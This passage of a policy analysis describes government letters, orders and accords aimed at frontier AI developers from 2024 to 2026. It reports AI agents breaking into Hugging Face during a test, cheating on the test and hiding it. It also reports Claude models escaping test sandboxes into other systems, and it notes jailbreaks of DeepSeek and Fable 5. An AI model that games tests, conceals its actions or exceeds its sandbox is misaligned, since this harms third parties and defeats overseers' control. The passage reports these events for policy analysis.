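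It is much less clear that DeepSeek's promise to test its models changed them. R1-0528, released five months after the company signed, answered 94% of malicious requests in CAISI's jailbreak test. DeepSeek could have tested the model as promised and still released it whatever the results. The White House commitments of 2023 had the same weakness.

Beijing seems to have had more influence over what the models say about politics. The House Select Committee on China says DeepSeek's model censors information in accordance with Chinese law. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. The Chinese text in its training data may explain part of that difference. But if the law explains much of it, Chinese authorities have changed how these models behave through binding rules rather than a voluntary pledge.

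## Public letters and rebukes to named developers

CAISI wrote its reports on Chinese models mainly for customers, but legislators and ministers have also made demands of individual companies, usually in a public letter. A company may respond by disclosing something late, answering questions in writing, or changing a product, for example so that it refuses to make certain images. It may also change a safety practice, meaning how it tests, secures or releases its models from then on. A changed practice matters most for severe risks because it also affects models the company has yet to build, but it is the hardest response for outsiders to confirm.

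### Google and the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety report

In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, published on 29 August 2025, British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The letter lists 63 signatories, up from the 60 TIME reported at publication. The signatories asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models, and to state which government agencies and outside groups test each model, and when.

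The letter had no legal power. Volunteers from the campaign group PauseAI UK had emailed their representatives asking them to sign. The signatories included a former defence secretary, two bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, but they signed as individuals, not as a committee. Britain also had no law on frontier models that anyone could enforce against Google. TIME noted that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said in 2024 that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but that the government had reportedly delayed its plans in February 2025.

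Google had published most of its safety information months before the letter, according to TIME and the timeline in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, without a safety report |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini says the model has no report because the release is experimental |
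| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card that does not mention outside testing |
| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document that mentions outside testers but does not name them |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 2 and 7 July | The British government answers two parliamentary questions about Google's compliance |
| 29 August | PauseAI UK publishes the letter |

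The letter therefore cannot have caused Google to publish the model card or the later reports. Press criticism might have prompted Google to publish them. Fortune (2025) pointed out on 9 April that the missing report also appeared to break Google's promise to the White House. But Google had already said it would publish a model card when the model left its experimental stage.

In response to the letter, a Google spokesperson told the press that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that UK AISI and other outside groups had tested the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had given UK AISI the model only after releasing it on 25 March.

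Google had not disclosed these names before. In April, it did not answer when Fortune asked directly whether UK AISI was involved, so the letter and reporters' questions about it probably prompted the disclosure. The disclosure came five months after the release and met part of one demand for one model. In its statements to TIME and Fortune, Google did not agree to change its definition of deployment or to publish a timetable.

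Whether Google broke its promise is less clear than the letter suggests. The Seoul text asks companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and Google said it had done so and was only late in publishing the results. In its own background document, PauseAI accuses Google of breaking only the "spirit" of that promise. PauseAI makes a stronger charge about the promise to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in testing, because Google had not done so even when journalists asked. But the Seoul text sets no deadline after a release for this explanation.

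The British government responded without taking a side. When an MP asked for its assessment of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the minister Feryal Clark answered on 7 July that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and welcomed Google's latest safety framework (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google*, 2025). Parallel Parliament records almost the same answer to another question five days earlier. UK AISI was part of Clark's department, so the government presumably knew whether the institute had tested the model and could have said so weeks before Google did.

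There is some evidence that Google later changed its practice. According to an MP's question in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Google gave UK AISI access to its next major model, Gemini 3, before release. The minister who answered would not discuss which models the institute had received. If the MP was right, Google improved on its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, Google DeepMind had already given UK AISI access to its models by June 2024, so it may have returned to its earlier practice. The two organisations had also been working together for two years when they announced a research partnership in AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. The timing shows only that the letter could have contributed to the change.

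Some other developers were as slow as Google or slower. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, the same time Google took to publish its first model card. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published nothing on its safety when the letter appeared. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said the group chose Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. That makes sense for a British campaign, but it left out companies with similar or worse records.

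### Senators' letters to OpenAI in 2024

In the summer of 2024, members of Congress sent OpenAI three letters in less than three weeks. Former employees had accused the company of rushing its safety tests and of using exit agreements to stop staff from criticising it.

Five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, wrote to OpenAI first, on 22 July. They asked 12 questions, published by Schatz's office (2024), and requested answers by 13 August. The questions included whether OpenAI would keep a promise to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research, stop enforcing the exit agreements, and let government agencies test its next foundation model before release. On 1 August Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, requested copies of the revised staff agreements and records of any employee's request to speak to federal authorities. A week later, Senator Warren and Representative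 Trahan (2024), both Democrats, asked about whistleblowers and Altman's financial interests.

A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but a company has no legal duty to answer a letter from individual members. Grassley was the senior member of the minority party on the Budget Committee, so he could not issue one alone. Warren and Trahan, however, said they wanted to find out whether Congress needed to intervene. OpenAI may have worried more about the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, because whistleblowers had complained to the agency in July that the staff agreements were illegal.

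OpenAI answered the five senators on 31 July, about two weeks before their deadline, and Altman added some details on social media the next day. Most of what the company and Altman described had begun before the senators sent their letter.

| Subject | What OpenAI said | What it had already done |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for safety | It would keep the 20% promise, over several years | It made the promise in July 2023 |
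| Exit agreements | It would not enforce non-disparagement terms, unless both sides had agreed not to disparage each other | It voided the terms in May 2024 |
| Reporting concerns | Staff could use an anonymous "Integrity Line" | It opened the line in March 2024 |
| Government testing | It was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access | Talks were under way by 1 August, and it signed the agreement later that month |

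The answer on computing resources was the least satisfactory. In May, Fortune (2024) had cited about half a dozen people who said that OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the promised 20%, and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI had since disbanded the team. In a post quoted by NDTV (2024), Altman now described the promise as covering "safety efforts across the entire company". Under that reading, OpenAI could count work by any team, and outsiders had no way to check the total. The senators had asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI no longer planned to honour the promise, so by saying that it did, the company avoided giving a number.

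OpenAI had already dropped the exit terms in May, after Vox exposed them. In July it sent staff a further message and updated its documents. Grassley's staff first asked for records that month, and the five senators sent their letter. But the whistleblowers had also written to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 July, and the Washington Post had reported their complaint on 13 July. Any of these could have prompted the update, or OpenAI could have been finishing the changes it began in May.

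OpenAI's agreement with the US AI Safety Institute was a real change in safety practice, and the company signed it about five weeks after the senators asked for something similar. The senators' letter may have encouraged Altman to announce the talks, but it probably did not start them. Altman wrote that his team "has been working" on the agreement, which suggests that the talks began before the letter. The institute also reached an agreement with Anthropic at the same time, although the senators had written only to OpenAI.

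OpenAI's spokesperson responded to Grassley's letter by telling the press that the company's policy protected employees who contacted the government, but OpenAI was slower to provide documents. Grassley's staff had asked for its employee agreements on 19 and 29 July, and Press Herald (2024) reported on 2 August that they had not received them.

The written answers were still useful to other legislators. Warren and Trahan quoted them a week later and asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had punished anyone for making one. They also asked whether the agreement with the institute would let the institute delay or stop a release. The institute's announcement later that month mentioned no such power.

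### Japan's request over Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. Users quickly filled the app with characters from Japanese animation and games. Japan's Cabinet Office asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright, and Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible for AI and intellectual property strategy, made the request public on 10 October. He described anime and manga as "irreplaceable treasures".

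Japan's new AI law gave Kiuchi little to threaten OpenAI with. Under the AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, the government can investigate cases where AI harms people's rights, then give companies guidance and advice. Companies have a duty to try to cooperate, but the act contains no fines. If a company refuses, the government can publicise what it found. The act therefore relies on the same tools as a voluntary scheme. OpenAI did face some threat of compulsion under copyright law, because the owners of the characters could have sued.

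OpenAI announced its main change a week before the minister, Kiuchi, disclosed the request. It had originally expected copyright owners to opt out if they did not want their characters in Sora. On 3 October, Altman wrote in a blog post that the company would give owners more detailed control, closer to the opt-in system it used for people's faces. The request cannot have caused this announcement unless officials contacted OpenAI privately in the first three days after the launch, but it may have affected how quickly or thoroughly OpenAI carried out the change.

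Japanese complaints could still have played a part, since Altman's post mentioned the popularity of Japanese content. But American film studios were also objecting, and OpenAI needed good relations with them if it wanted to license their characters.

The announcement concerned a change to what Sora would produce and did not settle whether OpenAI could train the model on Japanese works. In late October the Content Overseas Distribution Association, which represents Japanese publishers and studios, asked OpenAI to stop using its members' works for training without permission.

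### Grok and sexualised images

Around the start of January 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real women, and some of children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly. Officials in several countries demanded that X and xAI stop this.

Many of these officials had legal powers, unlike the parliamentarians who wrote to Google, so the episode shows what happens when public criticism comes with a credible threat. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can fine a platform up to 10% of its worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act, and can ask a court to block it. The European Commission can impose fines of up to 6% under the Digital Services Act. India could challenge X's protection from liability for what its users post, while Indonesia and Malaysia could block the service.

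| Date in January 2026 | Officials | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | India gives X 72 hours to report what it has done | |
| 5 | Ofcom says it has made urgent contact with X and xAI | |
| 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, says all options are on the table | |
| 9 | | X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers |
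| 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X says Grok will no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for paying users |
| 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | |

X introduced the subscriber limit after threats and formal demands, but before any country blocked Grok or Ofcom opened its investigation. The limit was weak, and Starmer's office complained that it merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. X announced the broader restriction five days later, after two countries had blocked Grok and two authorities had opened investigations.

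This order of events fits the view that companies concede more as governments get closer to compelling them. It does not show which government influenced X most, or whether X would have acted without any of them. The public was angry throughout, and on 9 January three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, which could have lost the company many users. The California investigation and the broader restriction came on the same day, so X had probably prepared the restriction before it heard from California. The European Commission's investigation came too late to have caused either change.

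Both restrictions were incomplete product changes. Journalists who tested Grok afterwards still obtained sexualised images of real people, including through its separate app. The restrictions also did not commit xAI to testing its next image tool more carefully before release.

### Letters after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony by METR's president, Chris Painter, that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. They had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it.

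Three US senators asked OpenAI to share more information than it had published. Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent the company 16 questions and a request for documents in a letter dated 9 September (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), with a deadline of 1 October. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report on the incident (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for records in a letter of the same date and raised reports that OpenAI had restricted an independent audit (Office of Senator Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026). Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models.

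Hawley had more power than most of the members who wrote in 2024 because he chaired a Senate subcommittee, and he used that position to open an investigation and hold a hearing. According to Hawley, Altman declined an invitation to testify at the hearing on 30 September.

In OpenAI's first public response, a spokesperson said the company had carried out an extensive investigation and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had also replied to an August letter from Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, but Casar wrote in a follow-up letter that the company had not explained what became of the credentials and data its models took, or whether it had identified every unauthorised action. He added that OpenAI and METR had both described the instructions given to the agents, but neither had released them. OpenAI's written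 answer therefore left out much of what an outside investigator would need.

The largest changes in safety practice came before the senators sent their September letters, so the letters cannot have caused them. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Altman had said by 20 August that the company was also holding back a larger training run while it put new safeguards in place. Altman said its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI may have expected questions from Congress, but the breach and its own test results were reason enough to slow down.

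Within weeks OpenAI also faced demands that were harder to decline than a hearing. California's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026), and the Federal Trade Commission later confirmed that it had issued one too. On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, seeking a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computer systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

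Some legislators used the incident to argue for new rules. Blumenthal said it showed the need for a bill he and Hawley introduced in 2025, which would require developers to give the Department of Energy information about advanced systems before deploying them. In Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister rather than to OpenAI. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what rules required companies to report such incidents. At the hearing, Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, raised the concern that companies may never report many incidents involving AI agents, which would leave legislators unable to write to them about those incidents.

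## The American pre-release review of 2026 and the export order against Anthropic

Letters from legislators usually reach a developer after the public has the model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most powerful models before release. The order disclaimed any power to license them. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

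| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May | The White House calls off the signing of a draft order |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The department lets selected organisations use Mythos 5. OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners at the government's request |
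| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 4 August | Officials show the review framework to selected companies |

### What the June order offered

CAISI already had testing agreements with five developers when the White House planned this wider review. On 19 May the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on a draft order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), and the President seemed likely to sign it two days later. The White House had invited leading AI executives before it abruptly postponed the signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. Lobbying had reportedly cut the review period from 90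 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* applies to "covered frontier models" but does not define them. It directs officials to build a classified set of tests for cyber capability. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides what result makes a model "covered". Because the tests concern only cyber capability, the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model covered.

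Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that the 30 days run before the first outside release, which may come well before the public one. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 October and release it publicly on 1 November, the government's access could start on 1 September.

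Because the threshold is classified, a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered. A developer that takes part also helps choose the trusted partners, some of whom will presumably be its customers, and gets protection for its confidential information. Goodwill may matter more than these incentives. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

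The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. It also leaves intact every power that departments already hold under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, so the government could still restrict a model after reviewing it.

### The export order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers meant to block dangerous cyber requests.

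Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told officials, including the Treasury Secretary, about the findings.

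Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Gizmodo reports that it had less than 90 minutes to comply. The letter forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

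#### The legal instrument

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors to specific Chinese customers. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export", so an export rule could apply to a foreign engineer at Anthropic's offices.

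Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain it.

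Both grounds were open to challenge. Anthropic's customers send requests to its computers and receive answers, but never the model itself. The department had said in three advisory opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) that remote access to software without a transfer of technology or source code is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power. The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the letter covered all foreigners, including Britons and Canadians.

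Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent the Commerce Department 12 questions on 18 June. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked whether the department had followed the statute's procedure for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. They also asked whether anyone had invited Anthropic to pause or fix the model voluntarily before the order. This matters here because, if nobody had asked, the government had skipped the voluntary step.

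#### The stated reasons and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details, but that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. The two explanations are compatible, because a foreign intelligence service could not get Mythos 5 from Anthropic, but anyone could sign up for Fable 5 and try to get past its safeguards.

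Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and it exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that new releases would essentially stop if other companies had to withdraw a model over a finding like this.

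This is a strong objection if the tests are right, but Anthropic ran them itself and had a lot to lose. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had recently filed to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. An open letter from more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts gives its position some support, although some of them may have wanted the models for their own work. The government has not published the evidence it acted on, so outsiders cannot properly weigh the two accounts.

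Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The order is harder to explain because officials had already examined the model. Anthropic says it worked with the US government and UK AISI to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. If so, the government reversed its decision three days after launch.

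### Was it political leverage?

Many observers suspected that the jailbreak was a pretext for the export order. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two were in court over the designation when the export order came. EFF, a digital rights group, observed that other models with similar offensive abilities faced only the voluntary system.

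Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was, because a government would eventually take such claims at face value.

Some evidence counts against reading the order simply as punishment. The original report came from Amazon, which had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic. Two weeks after the order, the government also restricted the release of OpenAI's next model, though OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon. The department withdrew the controls in under three weeks, and the reported terms include no concession on military use. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in early July, so if officials wanted to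 win that dispute, they gave up their best leverage without any apparent gain.

A narrower version of the suspicion is more plausible. The government did gain more say over Anthropic's future releases, which it wanted, but its security concern may still have been sincere. The earlier quarrel may have made officials quicker to use a harsh measure against Anthropic than they would have been against another company.

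### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5. He wrote in a letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but he did not elaborate. Axios quoted the letter in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that he also reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

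Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had acted "in close coordination with the US government to address the risks" (Asokan, 2026, *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*). Anthropic's commitments included proactively detecting and addressing security problems, according to the German broadcaster DW.

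Anthropic's account on 30 June is more detailed. It had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, at the cost of interrupting harmless coding work more often. It also made four commitments:

- to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, and to assign staff to help with the testing
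- to report significant jailbreaks to officials quickly and share the new safeguards for testing
- to set up teams and provide computing power for joint research
- to work toward a common voluntary standard for the industry

Anthropic describes these as a combination of existing work and new proposals, so the order did not cause all of them. The classifier is the clearest effect, because the company built it in response to the report that prompted the order. It may have done little for safety, since Anthropic says the technique never exposed Mythos-level abilities and that CAISI's researchers judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the government cut hundreds of millions of people off from a product for nearly three weeks for a modest fix to an already good safeguard.

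The commitment to provide access could matter more because it applies to future models. It has no stated penalty, but Anthropic had just seen that the government could act against the company without one.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Two White House offices had asked the company to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 partners got access, and Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving it "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

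In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the government's request, but that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It described the arrangement as the strongest path to a broader release within weeks, which suggests OpenAI thought refusing would delay that release longer than complying.

CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Altman said officials raised concerns for the company to resolve, and he called the process a "collaborative back and forth". Quartz reported on 9 July that the administration had approved a general release after 13 days.

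This is some of the best evidence in the record that a government request changed a frontier release, because the developer said so at the time and plainly disliked it. OpenAI's safety framework did not seem to require the restriction, since the company had concluded that Sol, the flagship version, was below its Critical threshold for cyber capability. The size of the effect is less certain, because OpenAI gave its own safety reasons for a phased release, and Fortune (2026) reported that it planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch. OpenAI might have held back the general release for much of that time without the request, but it would hardly have asked officials to vet its first customers one at a time.

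However, OpenAI attributed the restriction to the government's request and not to an alarming result in a government test.

### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August they showed it at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. They did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) described the document as recently completed, but Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) said it was unclear whether the text was final.

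The public has learned about the framework from people who attended or heard about the briefings. Axios reported in *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define either of the last two conditions. Several officials, rather than a single agency, will conduct the review. Nolan (2026) adds in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials want models as close to launch-ready as possible. Reviewing models that late makes the results more relevant to the product people will use but leaves less time to fix a serious problem.

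During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs, and limit its own employees' access. This could be a heavy burden for a company whose engineers use its newest model in their daily work. The requirement is also the most interesting safety measure in the framework, because companies can run dangerous models internally long before they release them. An unreleased model was partly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

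#### Why smaller developers objected

Companies that officials had not invited did not know what the framework contained. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported a worry that these companies might stay out of the review because they knew too little about it. A small developer that had never seen the terms could hardly weigh the drawbacks of a 30-day review against its benefits.

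The framework excludes open-weight models, so they avoid review but also miss any approval it confers. Nolan reports that their developers feared customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. Some developers did not know whether they could submit an open model voluntarily. Others saw an advantage in the exclusion because companies trying to catch up with the leaders would face fewer obstacles.

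The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. A voluntary review depends on developers wanting the American government's approval, and Moonshot and Alibaba have much less reason to want it than OpenAI does.

Critics outside the industry objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who had questioned OpenAI about its whistleblowers in 2024, wanted a civilian agency to run the review publicly.

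The White House declined to comment to Axios and did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. But officials told companies they would hold a public event about it later that month. According to Mitchell (2026), in the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, they also said they were considering adding open-weight models. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, which may reassure their developers but does not help them win customers.

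The government has a reasonable case for classifying the cyber tests, since publishing them could show a foreign government what the NSA fears. But that hardly justifies withholding the procedure, because officials could say who reviews a model, how long the review takes and how a company can apply without revealing any test questions.

### Which releases went through review

Developers do not have to disclose that they took part, and the government has published no list, so the record since June is patchy.

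| Model | Government access before general release | What happened to the release |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Yes, through existing cooperation | No reported delay before launch. The export order came three days after it |
| GPT-5.6 (June and July) | Yes | About 20 partners for 13 days, then a general release |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber (July) | Yes, according to Google | No reported delay |
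| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Unclear | OpenAI delayed it for several weeks, citing its own tests |
| Gemini 4 | Unclear | Unclear whether review affected it |

The first three reviews happened before officials presented the framework, so they show that developers would cooperate with the government but do not show how the framework works.

GPT-6 Astra, which was rated Critical for cyber capability, would have been the obvious first case. Officials presented the framework on 4 August, which left just enough time for a full 30-day review before the model's release on 3 September. The release also followed the pattern the order describes. Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and that paying customers were to follow within days. OpenAI restricted the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small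 group of trusted testers.

But the pattern alone does not show that the government chose those organisations, as it had chosen the ones for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had openly blamed the government for restricting GPT-5.6 but attributed Astra's delay to its own tests, so the government probably did not cause most of that delay.

### A credible threat, or never voluntary?

On one reading of these events, the export order made voluntary review credible by showing developers that the government would act against a model that worried it, which gave them more reason to cooperate. The timing supports this reading. OpenAI accepted unprecedented limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order, and Anthropic promised earlier access to future models to resolve its own case. Even after the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which partners could use Mythos 5.

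The weakness of this reading is that Anthropic had cooperated. It gave the government access to Fable 5, reportedly received approval, and still lost the product. A threat encourages cooperation only if cooperating makes the punishment less likely. In the compliance model set out earlier, let p₁ be the chance of compulsion if a developer refuses review and p₀ the chance if it takes part. The government always knows who has refused, so q is 1. The public usually does not know, so R is close to zero. A developer then takes part if

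C < (p₁ − p₀) × S

Suppose again that taking part costs $10 million and compulsion would cost $60 million. If refusing carries a 30% chance of compulsion and taking part carries none, taking part avoids an expected $18 million in compulsion costs, so the developer takes part. If developers who take part still face a 20% chance, taking part avoids only $6 million, so the developer refuses. The export order probably raised both chances. A clear rule about what happens to models that pass would have lowered the chance for developers who take part, but the framework is secret, and Lutnick reserved the right in his letter of 26 June to adjust the controls.

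The other reading is that review was never voluntary, and the export order only made that obvious. The GPT-5.6 release fits this reading well, because no law required OpenAI to let officials approve its customers, yet the company waited for their permission before launching to the public. Chatham House described the wider pattern as a shift towards "ad hoc government control".

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024, long before anyone used export law against a hosted model, and they got useful security work out of it. Review seems to have become less voluntary in June 2026, at least for the developers closest to the frontier. A developer that refused review and launched a powerful closed model anyway would test this. No such case has become public, perhaps because developers did not want to risk the government's response.

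The government may have had little power to enforce the order. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes its authority over remotely hosted models as unsettled. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had asked a court to strike down the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the Commerce Department's powers. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, which gave the court less reason to decide the question. The department can therefore still threaten to use the same power, and a developer that defied the threat would risk losing a flagship product while the courts decided.

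## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on how developers control their models from training onwards. The June order, by contrast, invited developers to show the government a model shortly before release. The accord followed a summer in which models broke into other organisations' computers during testing by the models' developers.

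### Why the White House called the meeting

OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Meta reported an incident of its own in August. By mid-September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

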